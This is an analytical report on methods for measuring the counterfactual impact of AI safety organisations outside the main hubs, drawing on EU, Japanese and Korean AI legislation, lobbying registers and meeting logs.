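# Measuring the counterfactual impact of AI safety organisations outside the main hubs

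## What counterfactual impact means, and which organisations are in question

AI safety organisations are research groups, think-tanks and training programmes that try to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The field has somewhat more than a thousand full-time staff, and most of its people and money are in two main hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Smaller teams in Paris, Brussels, Manila, Tokyo and elsewhere do similar work, and several of them claim to have shaped laws, research or careers. Judging such a claim requires knowing the group's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because the world without the group never existed.

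AI safety organisations mostly do research, advise governments and companies, and train people, and many do all three. GovAI, a research centre based in London, is an example from a main hub. In 2025 its researchers published analyses on topics such as the data governments need to track AI's economic effects, and they answered requests for expert input from AI companies and public bodies. The centre also ran a three-month fellowship for 74 people, with cohorts in Washington and London.

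There does not seem to be a current public count of staff or money by city. The nearest thing is a survey that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, commissioned in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) contains notes by the contractor, who spent several weeks estimating the headcount and annual spending of every organisation in the field. MATS owns the data and was expected to publish a report later that year. The notes show that such counts can be unreliable because one person may have roles at several organisations, and some organisations work only partly on AI risk. One man held senior positions at four organisations, because he had funded many groups and often took an advisory or leadership role in them. A fellowship for young researchers spent perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI risk and the rest on subjects such as biosecurity and climate.

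Job adverts give a rougher picture. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of AI safety vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of the 386 posts in public institutions, 215 were at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests AI models for the British government. Most of the 386 were in the US and the UK, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the EU. An older, undated tally from the same board, in *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, put 61 of 112 roles in San Francisco and 16 in London, together 69% of the total, and 35 elsewhere, including remote work. Adverts are a poor proxy for staff numbers because employers fill many posts without advertising them, and an English-language board may well list a larger share of the vacancies in Berkeley than of those in Tokyo.

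### The organisations

A non-hub organisation is one whose staff and intended influence are mainly outside the Bay Area and London. Six of them come up repeatedly in this report.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris has a team of seven, according to the CV of its director, Segerie (2026). He divides its work into French policy, the EU's AI Act and a campaign for binding international "red lines". *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026) advertised posts at CeSIA in May 2026. SaferAI, also French, specialises in risk management. In *The EU Code of Practice*, its founder, Campos (2025), described advising governments, public AI safety institutes and companies, and co-writing a safety framework for the Abu Dhabi technology firm G42.

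Pour Demain is a think-tank that started in Switzerland and also works on EU rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many different tasks. Jimmy Farrell leads that work, according to his OECD profile page. The Future Society is harder to place because the nonprofit describes itself in its *Press Room* as based in both the US and Europe, so only its European programme fits the definition.

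In Asia, the clearest example is AI Safety Asia, which started in 2024 and works from Manila. It trains people, convenes officials and publishes research. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*, last updated in March 2026, lists it as active. One of its founders wrote a report with the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank. *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) argued that debates on AI safety often under-represent voices from the region. Japan has the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), which Takahashi (2024), a researcher at Keio University and the RIKEN institute, presented to an open forum on AI governance. Its most recent public activity is only an announcement of a new chapter from 1 January 2026 on "intelligence symbiosis", the idea that humans and AIs should flourish side by side.

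All six differ from the digital-rights and human-rights groups that lobby on the same laws. Roughly, a safety group wants a rule to lower the chance of catastrophe, while a rights group wants it to protect people from things like surveillance and discrimination. These aims overlap, but a single document can serve one better than the other. Segerie counts the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text on how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, as a success for CeSIA, with recommendations "included verbatim in the final draft". But seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act were alarmed that the third draft made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The human-rights group WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of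 Practice*, welcomed the final Code as a significant step but still called for stronger, enforceable standards. An evaluator who measures the influence of "civil society" on the Code therefore has to decide which groups' aims to count.

### Output, outcome and impact

An output is something an organisation makes or does, such as a report, a course or a meeting. An outcome is a change outside the organisation, such as a clause in a law, a new safety practice at a company or a researcher in a new post. Impact is the part of the outcome that exists because of the organisation.

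Published claims tend to cover only outputs, the first of these. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think-tank that covers several emerging technologies, had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025. Under the heading "Impact showcase", its *CFG Annual Report 2025* gives 1,290 registered event guests and figures for audience growth. An AI Safety Asia press release likewise gives a figure of more than 2,000 people "engaged" since 2024. Segerie's claim about the Code, if right, describes an outcome, because the wording reached an official text. To call it impact, one would also have to show that the drafters would have written something different without CeSIA.

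Outcomes also need a date, because a clause that looks like a success when a law passes may not bind anyone for some time. Ibrahim reported in *EU backslides on AI rules*, for the Swiss broadcaster's news site, that the European Commission later moved to delay parts of the AI Act.

### A difference between two probabilities

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, an organisation's counterfactual impact is $p_1 - p_0$, where $p_1$ is the probability of the outcome with the organisation and $p_0$ is the probability without it. For a quantity, such as the number of people working on a problem, the impact is the expected amount with the organisation minus the expected amount without it. Impact can be negative, since a clumsy campaign can make the outcome it was meant to promote less likely.

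Suppose a parliament is close to passing an AI law, and a small group is lobbying for one clause in it, a duty to report serious incidents.

| | With the group | Without the group | Counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law passes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| The clause is in it | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The group had little effect on the law (0.02) but a considerable effect on the clause (0.30), so it would be taking credit for the wrong thing if its website said "we helped pass the AI law". The larger effect is not necessarily the more valuable one. If the whole law matters fifteen times as much as the clause, the two effects are equal in value, because 0.30 is fifteen times 0.02.

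Evaluators usually arrive after the clause is already in the text, so they instead have to estimate how likely it is that the clause needed the group, given that it passed. If the group's lobbying never hurt the clause's chances, the 0.50 splits into 0.20 where the clause would have passed anyway and 0.30 where it passed only because of the group. The probability that the clause needed the group is then 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. The same calculation for the law gives about 0.02. If the lobbying sometimes did hurt, by hardening opposition to a clause that would otherwise have passed, then 0.60 is a minimum, because the probability that the clause passed only because of the group must be more than 0.30 to offset the cases where lobbying defeated it.

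All of this depends on the baseline, $p_0$, where "without the group" means the same world with the group removed and everyone else free to react. Its staff would have taken other jobs, its funders would have spent the money elsewhere, and another lobbyist might have noticed the gap. A different country with no such group is a poor baseline because safety groups probably set up where officials already take an interest, so comparing capitals with and without one would credit the group with the interest that drew it there.

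Some of an organisation's staff might have contributed to the field without it. According to *Jimmy Farrell*, Pour Demain's EU policy lead previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of a European Parliament committee. He might have made some of the same contributions to the debate in another job. For other people, the alternative may be a move to a main hub. In *Announcing our San Francisco office*, UK AISI gave the chance to "hire more top talent" as a reason for opening there. If a Paris group keeps a researcher who would otherwise have gone to London or San Francisco, it adds a person in Paris but may not add anyone to the field as a whole.

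### Contribution, acceleration and displacement

Contribution is one of three ideas often mistaken for counterfactual impact. An organisation contributes to an outcome if it is one of several causes, whether or not it is decisive. If the drafters of the Code drew on CeSIA's suggestions alongside similar ones from other participants, CeSIA contributed, whatever its $p_1 - p_0$.

Acceleration means bringing about sooner something that would have happened anyway. SaferAI had published a framework that combined AI companies' safety practices with older methods of risk management, and Campos says the Code has since largely improved on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the drafters would have reached the same approach six months later without the framework. SaferAI's effect would then be six months of earlier protection. Subtracting the counterfactual outcome from the actual one captures this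 effect only if the outcome includes a date. For example, the difference could be 1 for "in place by August" and 0 for "in place by the following February".

Displacement occurs when someone else would have done the same work or filled the same post, which cancels the effect. Segerie lists a role from 2026 to 2028 as an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office, in a consortium that covers the risk of harmful manipulation. If his consortium had not got the work, the office would presumably have hired another. His consortium's impact is then any difference in quality between the two, which could be large or zero.

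### When two groups are each enough

An outcome is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose groups A and B both press for a clause, and either one alone would certainly have secured it. Without A, the clause still passes because of B, so A's impact is $1 - 1 = 0$, and by the same reasoning so is B's. But without both groups the clause fails, so their joint impact is 1.

The AI Act's coverage of general-purpose AI may be a real example. Safety groups wanted the law to cover such models, and so did people with quite different concerns. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* announced a policy brief, written by researchers who study AI's social harms and signed by more than 50 others, which argued that these models must not be exempt. It is not known whether either group would have been enough alone, and governments had reasons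 of their own.

If B is certain to carry on, a funder should expect nothing extra from a grant to A, and the same holds for B if A is certain to carry on. The two zeros don't justify cutting both groups, because then neither would be left to do the work. Methods exist for sharing credit between A and B, and they matter most for calculating cost per result.

### Why distance makes it harder

These problems affect London organisations too, but a small group far from the hubs has less to measure and fewer people in a position to measure it. GovAI trained 74 fellows in one year, which is at least enough people to compare with the applicants it turned away. CeSIA's seven staff had one Code of Practice to influence, and there is no Code drafted without them to compare it with.

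Language can also make impact harder to see. ALIGN's effects, if it has any, would show up largely in Japanese documents, and part of CeSIA's in French ones, while an evaluator in California will search mostly in English. Official procedures can be opaque even to participants. During the drafting of the Code, WITNESS complained of a "closed-doors process conducted with industry". It can also be hard to tell from abroad whether a group is doing anything. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes many websites with a mission statement, a contact address and nothing further, and adds that one of these groups may be working quietly.

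Funding for these organisations often comes from people who will never see their work. AI Safety Asia sought funding for an event around the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 through Manifund, a website where projects pitch to donors. A donor reading the pitch has little information beyond the group's own account. Larger funders have more staff to check such claims, but less reason to. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Macroscopic Ventures planned to give away $100 million in a single year, and a grant to a team of seven would be a small part of that.

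Evaluators do have indirect evidence: what governments were already planning, lobbying registers and meeting logs, wording that appears in both submissions and final rules, citations of research, interviews with officials, trainees' later careers, costs, funders' evaluations, and records of groups that closed or moved away.

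## What Brussels, Tokyo and Seoul were already doing

An evaluator needs a baseline for a policy claim such as CeSIA's, and the obvious starting point is what officials were already planning when the group began work. The table lists the main official steps in the EU, Japan and Korea beside the start years of five of the six non-hub groups, which are approximate because some groups were active before they registered. The Future Society is left out because it began earlier, in the US, and was commenting on EU policy by about 2020.

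| Year | European Union | Japan | Korea | Groups starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 Feb: Parliament asks for rules on robots and AI | July: draft guidelines for AI developers | | |
| 2018 | 25 Apr: AI strategy; 14 June: expert group | | | |
| 2019 | Apr: ethics guidelines | Mar: Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Dec: national AI strategy | |
| 2020 | 19 Feb: White Paper | | July: framework bill in the National Assembly | |
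| 2021 | 21 Apr: Commission proposes the AI Act | July: ministry panel sees no need for a general binding law | | Pour Demain |
| 2023 | | May to Oct: Hiroshima Process | Feb: subcommittee approves a merged bill | SaferAI, ALIGN |
| 2024 | 13 June: AI Act signed; 1 Aug: in force | Apr: AI Guidelines for Business | 26 Dec: Assembly passes the AI Basic Act | CeSIA, AI Safety Asia |
| 2025 | 10 July: Code of Practice | 28 May: parliament passes the AI Promotion Act | 21 Jan: promulgation | |
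| 2026 | 27 July: Omnibus changes in force | | 22 Jan: Basic Act in force | |

Four of the five groups started after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That release made AI urgent for officials, so anyone who compares a government's policy before and after a group's founding will also be measuring the effect of ChatGPT.

### The European Union

EU institutions were discussing AI rules well before this. In its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a European agency for robotics and AI and a register of advanced robots. Its members worried mainly about liability, meaning who pays when a robot causes harm. They also feared that Europe would have to follow standards set by other countries.

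The European Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018 and then appointed an expert group to advise on it. The Commission chose the 52 members from nearly 500 applicants, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). None of the six groups had a seat, but one member was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had helped to found and fund research groups on existential risk. The Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list him at the first meeting. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, belonged to the expert group until October 2018.

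The motives recorded in those minutes are mostly economic. The chair, a senior Commission official, told members that Europe lagged behind the US and Asia in investment and that this had to change. He also stressed fundamental rights. Members wanted one set of rules across Europe, so that companies would not face a different regime in each country, and they strongly supported keeping AI under human control.

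By 2020 the case for a law had become more specific. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that people would not take up AI they didn't trust, and that existing law had gaps. For example, EU product safety law did not clearly cover stand-alone software, and it concentrated on risks present at the time of sale, although AI products can change afterwards. Member states had also begun to act alone. Malta had a voluntary certification scheme, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for regulation in five levels of risk, from no rules to a complete ban. The main risks the white paper identified concerned fundamental rights, safety and liability. Its example of a safety risk was an autonomous car that misidentifies an object and causes an accident.

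The Commission then proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and the Council, which represents national governments, did so in May. ChatGPT was released between the proposal and adoption, and lawmakers settled the Act's duties for general-purpose AI in the same period. The Code of Practice went through several public drafts and came out the month before those duties began to apply.

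The latest change is the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers said compliance was a heavier burden than they had expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts the old deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, at August 2026 and August 2027. The new ones are 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who had wanted lighter rules, called the changes more cosmetic than real and thought Brussels had only given itself more time.

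This delay matters less to safety groups than to rights groups, because the duties on makers of general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those companies since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

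### Japan

For most of this period Japan preferred soft law, meaning guidelines that companies follow voluntarily. In 2016 its communications minister proposed common principles for AI development to the G7 countries, and the ministry published draft guidelines the following year. They included a principle of "controllability", under which developers should pay attention to whether people could keep control of their systems. In 2021 an expert panel at the economy ministry concluded that general binding rules on AI were unnecessary for the time being.

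Generative AI then changed the agenda. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and used the Hiroshima summit in May to start the Hiroshima AI Process. By October the process had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. After the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Japan set up its own AI Safety Institute in February 2024.

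Japan's government sent parliament a bill in February 2025. According to its official summary, a new law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the technology. The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025, creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government measures, but contains no fines. The cabinet adopted the first basic plan under the Act on 23 December 2025.

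ALIGN began in 2023, when Tokyo was changing direction. A G7 presidency, a summit and the arrival of ChatGPT also coincided with that change, and there is almost no public evidence that would separate ALIGN's influence from theirs.

### Korea

Korean legislators began proposing AI framework bills in 2020, and in February 2023 a subcommittee of the National Assembly merged seven of them and approved the result. The merged bill never reached a final vote and lapsed in May 2024, when the Assembly's term ended. That month Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. The new Assembly started again with nineteen bills, merged them, and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. Its first article lists people's rights and dignity, quality of life and national competitiveness as the law's purposes.

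Amendments to South Korea's AI Basic Act on public procurement and vulnerable groups took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), a newspaper article on the Act's first six months. Officials have so far put guidance ahead of penalties. At a trade event on 6 October, Amazon Web Services' head of AI policy for the region, whose company benefits from this leniency, called it the right order (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

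Few, if any, Korean safety groups appear to have a public record of work on the bill. AI Safety Asia, in Manila, began only when the Assembly had nearly finished the bill. The best-known Korean campaigners on the Act were rights organisations, which mostly thought it too weak.

### Dating an idea's first official appearance

The simplest way to build a baseline is to find the earliest official document that contains an idea. If officials published the idea before a group existed, they can't have got it from that group.

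On this test, non-hub safety groups can't claim credit for the AI Act's structure. Its risk levels resemble those in the German Data Ethics Commission's scheme, which the European Commission described in 2020, before Pour Demain, SaferAI or CeSIA existed. The ideas of a specialised European body and a register go back at least to Parliament's request in 2017. The register reappears in the Act as a public database of high-risk systems.

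How old the idea is depends on how narrowly one defines it. The agency Parliament had in mind would have supplied expertise on robotics, whereas the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. The idea of an EU body for AI dates from 2017 at the latest, but the idea of one that can demand documents from the makers of the largest models is several years newer. People who want to credit a group with the idea will tend to choose the narrow definition, and sceptics the broad one.

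Loss of control is a harder case. The European Parliament's draft robotics resolution warned that AI might outgrow human intelligence within a few decades and threaten humanity's ability to control its creation and to ensure "the survival of the species". Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)* reproduces this text in amendments from October 2016. By the vote four months later, Parliament had reduced the warning to a possibility that AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" in the long term, though the resolution still called for human control of intelligent machines at all times. The Commission left loss of control out of its main risks in 2020, but the 2025 Code of Practice includes it as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must always assess.

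Groups active after 2016 could still have influenced that part of the Code, because the idea had dropped out and somebody had to bring it back. An evaluator should therefore date the idea's return as well as its first appearance, and look at who was pressing for it in the months before it returned. Even when the dates rule a group out as the origin of an idea, they don't show that the idea would have survived without help.

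Someone who searches only EU documents in English would miss Japan's 2017 principle of controllability. In the places where such documents are hardest to find, they would conclude that official interest in controlling AI began later than it did.

### Comparing places with and without active groups

Another approach is to look at places that had no such group. By 2024 several safety groups were working on EU rules, Japan had one small network, and Korea had none that clearly worked on its bill. All three legislatures nevertheless passed an AI law within about a year of each other. Korea's even has safety duties for the largest models, those trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk from $10^{25}$.

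I think it is roughly true that a country needs no local safety group to get an AI law. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a clause about very large models, because the three places were watching each other. Two Japanese diplomats observed the EU expert group's first meeting. In 2017 the European Parliament was already citing Japan and South Korea among the countries considering rules, and the Korean press describes the Basic Act as the world's second AI law. Suppose that groups in Brussels had helped to get the EU's computing threshold adopted, and that Korean drafters had then borrowed the idea. Korea would look like a country that got the clause unaided, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the Brussels groups had no effect, when they had influenced both laws.

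A synthetic control is a more formal version of the same comparison. It compares the place under study with a weighted average of other places (the "donors"), with weights chosen so that the average matches the real place before the event in question. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the event. Economists used this method to study California's 1988 tobacco programme, with 38 other states as donors and nearly two decades of cigarette sales from before the programme to match.

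With the EU, Japan and Korea it fails at the first step. Let $y = 1$ if a place has passed an AI law and $0$ if it hasn't. The twin of the EU is

$$\hat{y}_{EU} = w\,y_{Korea} + (1-w)\,y_{Japan},$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Before June 2024 every $y$ is 0, so every value of $w$ matches perfectly and the data give no reason to prefer one. After that the gap between the EU and its twin is 1 until Korea's vote in December 2024, $1-w$ until Japan's in May 2025, and 0 from then on. Read literally, this would mean that safety groups brought Europe its law somewhere between six and twelve months early. But the Commission had tabled its proposal in April 2021, before most of the groups existed, and a head start of that kind is enough to explain the order.

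Having too few donors also makes it impossible to rule out chance. The usual check is to repeat the calculation as if each donor in turn were the place affected, and see how often a gap as large as the real one turns up. With $J$ donors, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(J+1)$. For California that was 1/39, or about 0.03. For the EU with two donors it is 1/3, so even the most striking result would be unconvincing. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 19 donors, and it isn't possible to find 19 countries with comparable legislatures that have no safety advocates of their own and don't follow what Brussels does. A finer outcome, such as a score for how strict each country's rules are, would at least give the method something to match, but someone would have to invent the score, and the result would depend heavily on how they did it.

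### Forecasts made at the time

Hindsight can't influence a forecast made before the outcome, and there is good evidence of this kind that an EU law was coming. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. The Commission did propose a law, but more than a year later than she had promised, and the first 100 days produced only the White Paper.

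The other official expectations were less accurate. A reader of the Japanese panel's 2021 report would not have expected a statute four years later, even a mild one. In February 2023, an observer could reasonably have predicted that Korea would pass an AI law that year, which would have been about a year too early. The EU's timetable for its own high-risk rules slipped by 12 to 16 months. Forecasts are weakest on dates, which evaluators most need when judging acceleration claims.

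If the forecasters knew that a group was lobbying for a clause, their forecast is an estimate of $p_1$, the probability with the group, not the baseline $p_0$. Evaluators can instead ask them how likely the clause would be if the group closed down. But groups often close when funders lose interest, so a careful forecaster may take the closure as a sign of falling support for the whole subject and give a figure below the true baseline.

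A surprising result also doesn't show that a group was influential. Suppose forecasters gave a clause a 0.20 chance without the group, and it passed. If the group's work had raised the chance to 0.50, the probability that the clause needed the group is 0.60, by the same calculation as before. If the work had raised it only to 0.25, that probability is 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. The forecast and the outcome are the same in both cases, so an evaluator still needs separate evidence about what the group changed. There seem to be no published forecasts for individual clauses of the three laws, so for now this method works only for the laws as a whole.

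### The law and its clauses

The EU would very likely have passed an AI law without any non-hub safety group. A formal proposal existed by April 2021, its motives had little to do with catastrophic risk, and governments did not want 27 different regimes. I would put the probability at 0.95 or higher, although this is a judgement. The same is roughly true of Korea, where legislators from several parties had been proposing bills since 2020. Japan is less clear because the government changed its mind between 2021 and 2025, but the reasons it gave were economic competition and public anxiety.

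Particular clauses are different because the official motives often leave them open. In the Omnibus, for example, late standards were a reason to postpone the high-risk rules but did not determine how to do it. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 tied the new dates to the availability of standards, while the final law has fixed dates, which Legal 500 takes as a warning to companies not to count on another extension. Either version would have met the stated aim. When officials have little preference between two wordings and few outsiders are paying attention, a well-argued letter from a team of seven could determine which one they choose.

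The European Union's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images would probably have passed even if no AI safety groups existed. It responded to a public scandal over "nudification" apps, and lawmakers justified it by the harm to women and children. So an evaluator can't assume a low baseline just because a claim is about a single clause.

Where to look for an organisation's impact also varies by country. Japan's Act places few obligations on companies, so a group there would have more to gain from trying to influence the detailed guidelines for business. In Korea, the government set the computing threshold in a decree after the Assembly had voted, a stage that attracts less attention than the vote.

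Earlier advocacy may have created some of this momentum. Someone put human survival into a parliamentary draft in 2016, Jaan Tallinn took part in 2018, and the Bletchley summit drew heavily on people from London's AI safety community before Korea took over as host. If advocates created interest that later looked independent, treating it all as baseline would hide their largest effect.

The extent of this influence is uncertain. Tallinn held one of 52 seats, and more than 400 unsuccessful applicants could have filled it. Officials at the time recorded their motives as investment, rights and product safety, concerns that would have existed anyway. The reply also concerns a different counterfactual. Removing CeSIA in 2024 leaves everything advocates did in 2018 in place, so a funder deciding on CeSIA's next grant can fairly count that earlier work as part of the baseline. Someone assessing what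 the whole field has achieved since 2014 can't do so, and would need to estimate what European officials would have thought about AI if nobody had ever warned them about losing control of it.

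## Lobbying registers and meeting logs in Brussels

A small group can't change a clause unless its argument reaches somebody who works on the text. In Brussels an evaluator can partly check whether it did, because the EU publishes a register of lobbyists and logs of their meetings with officials and politicians. A group can have many such meetings and change nothing, but the records give names, dates and subjects that don't depend on its own account.

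### What the EU publishes

The EU Transparency Register, which began in 2011, is a public database of organisations that try to influence EU decisions. According to Transparency International EU (2026), an anti-corruption group, it covers both direct and indirect attempts, so it includes think-tanks and charities as well as companies. Organisations must register to get certain kinds of access, such as a meeting with a senior Commission official, but there is no general legal duty to do so. An entry lists the organisation's goals, the EU laws it wants to influence, its lobbying staff, its finances and its main funders. Companies also declare what they spend on lobbying, but since September 2021 organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have not had to, so for many safety groups the register gives only a total budget.

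The duty to publish meetings has widened in stages.

| Who publishes | Since |
|---|---|
| Commissioners, their private offices ("cabinets") and directors-general | November 2014 |
| Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in key roles, such as those steering a bill | 2019 |
| All MEPs and their assistants | 2023, after the "Qatargate" bribery scandal |
| Commission managers, bringing the total to more than 1,400 officials, with minutes | around January 2025 |

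Commission officials covered by the new rules may meet only registered lobbyists, whereas MEPs may still meet unregistered ones. The rules caused a rush to register. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 17,269 registered organisations in April 2026, of which 4,112 had joined in 2025. The Commission had logged 27,523 meetings since December 2024, more than in the entire previous five-year term. An organisation whose recorded meetings doubled in 2025 may therefore have met officials no more often than before.

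Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) warned journalists that all the data are self-declared, except for the Commission's meetings and the badges that let lobbyists into Parliament. One of its examples was MCC Brussels, a think-tank that had operated without registering.

### Counting one organisation's meetings

The Future Society is a convenient case because it has been on the register since 2018. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces its entry from September 2024 and lists seven high-level meetings with the Commission.

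Two of the seven logged meetings took place on the same day in August 2022, with the same official and on the same subject. LobbyFacts warns that a meeting can appear twice if the Commission edits its record, so counting these two as one leaves six. The August 2022 meeting was about "strategic foresight" rather than AI, and excluding it leaves five, all on the AI Act. Four of these were with the same cabinet member, whom the log lists under two different commissioners. Three took place in the last nine weeks before negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023, when a good argument could still have affected the text.

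Meetings with MEPs are harder to count because MEPs enter organisations' names by hand. Kergueno found that only slightly over half of MEPs consistently use the registered name, and his own employer appears under at least three names. The unofficial site behind MP of the Week's *David Cormand* lists a March 2026 meeting between the French Green MEP and European Digital Rights (EDRI), a network of digital-rights groups, and marks EDRI as "not in register". EDRI has been on the register for years, so the label almost certainly comes from a name mismatch. An evaluator has to search for every variant of a name, including abbreviations and translations.

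Large gatherings are another problem for meeting counts. MP of the Week also lists Pour Demain Europe among the organisations one MEP met, in what looks like a single entry naming dozens of others, including Netflix and Meta. A roundtable of that size shouldn't count the same as an hour alone with the MEP.

An evaluator comparing a safety group with companies and digital-rights groups has to use the same months, the same officials and the same test for whether a meeting is about AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) has a usable test for Parliament, which counts a meeting if its title or the related file mentions AI in any language. This would miss a discussion of AI under a title like "Tech omnibus". The report also sorted lobbyists into types, but its "civil society" type would include both EDRI and The Future Society, so the evaluator must separate safety groups from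 rights groups by hand. No published count seems to do this.

### How much access safety groups have

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, and its 2023 report set out to show that big technology companies had undermined the AI Act. The report's counts are still useful because they come from public logs. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in the part of 2023 it covered, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten. MEPs recorded 277 meetings on AI by mid-October, of which 185 were with industry and about a tenth with civil society. The MEP count is less complete because most MEPs had no duty to publish their meetings at the time.

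In the first half of 2025, big technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission, 58 of them on AI, and 232 with MEPs on all subjects. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports these figures, the most recent on AI, from a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims. There seems to be no count of civil society's AI meetings for the same months.

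Across all subjects, Kergueno put the share of Commission meetings that involved NGOs at 16%. Corporate Europe Observatory put the civil society share at 7.8% for 2025, according to The Good Lobby (2026), but it counted only meetings with 13 commissioners. The lower figure may mean that civil society has less access to the most senior officials, or it may reflect a different choice of officials and categories.

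Differences in money are larger still. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports from the same study that the technology industry declares about €151 million a year for lobbying in Brussels, with Meta alone declaring €10 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, declared €446,619 for 2024, and Meta's budget is about 22 times as large. FLI's figure covers salaries and fees to a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, an automated check of the entry, reports that FLI listed six people, equivalent to 3.25 full-time lobbyists.

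The Future Society declared four people in its 2024 entry, equivalent to two full-time staff, and gave no lobbying figure. Its total budget for 2023 was €1,990,992, of which €365,000, or 18%, came from FLI. Without FLI, The Future Society would probably have been smaller, which affects the baseline for measuring FLI's impact.

There is little published evidence on the smaller groups. The clearest evidence of Pour Demain's activity is the MEP's entry above and its part in the Code of Practice. SaferAI and CeSIA also worked on the Code, but nobody appears to have published a count of meetings for any of the three. Following the steps above would produce one in about an afternoon, although it might show only a handful of meetings for teams this small.

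### Matching lobbyists' papers to politicians' speeches

Researchers have also looked for links between lobbyists and MEPs without relying on the logs. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) compared 48,970 position papers from 2,558 trade associations, unions and NGOs with 51,432 speeches and about 105,000 amendments by MEPs between 2014 and 2019.

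A language model first shortened each paper and speech to a few sentences, and for most amendments it wrote the sentence a lobbyist might have used to ask for that change. A second model turned each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For an MEP $m$ and a lobby $l$, the score is the similarity of their best-matching pair of texts:

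$$A(m,l) = \max_{s,\,d}\; v_s \cdot v_d$$

Here $s$ is one of the MEP's texts, $d$ is one of the lobby's, and $v_s$ and $v_d$ are their vectors. Two texts can be similar and still disagree, as with a speech for a data-sharing deal with the US and a paper against it. The researchers therefore added a version that ignores any pair that a third model rated more likely to contradict than to agree.

There is no list of true links, so the researchers checked the scores against two substitutes: whether an MEP and a lobby had retweeted each other, and whether later logs recorded a meeting between them. They measured the chance that a linked pair scores higher than an unlinked one, where 0.5 is guesswork. The version with the contradiction filter reached 0.76 for retweets and 0.77 for meetings. But a crude score based only on how much each side had written reached 0.65 and 0.72, so much of the apparent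 success may come from busy MEPs and busy lobbies having more contact.

In aggregate, the links followed ideology. Social and environmental groups matched left-leaning parties, while the technology, farming and pharmaceutical lobbies matched parties further right. Individual links are much less reliable. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the method caught 32.5% of the retweet links and also flagged 5% of the unlinked pairs. The 666 MEPs and 1,676 lobbies with Twitter accounts make about 1.1 million pairs, of which only 8,754 had a retweet link. The method would therefore flag roughly 2,800 linked pairs and 55,000 unlinked ones, so only about one in twenty flagged pairs would have a retweet link. The others aren't necessarily errors, because they may include many pairs who agree but never retweeted each other.

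Suresh and colleagues warned that a link between a lobby and an MEP does not show that the lobby influenced the MEP, just that the two probably hold similar views on some issue. They published only aggregate results to avoid harming individual MEPs' reputations.

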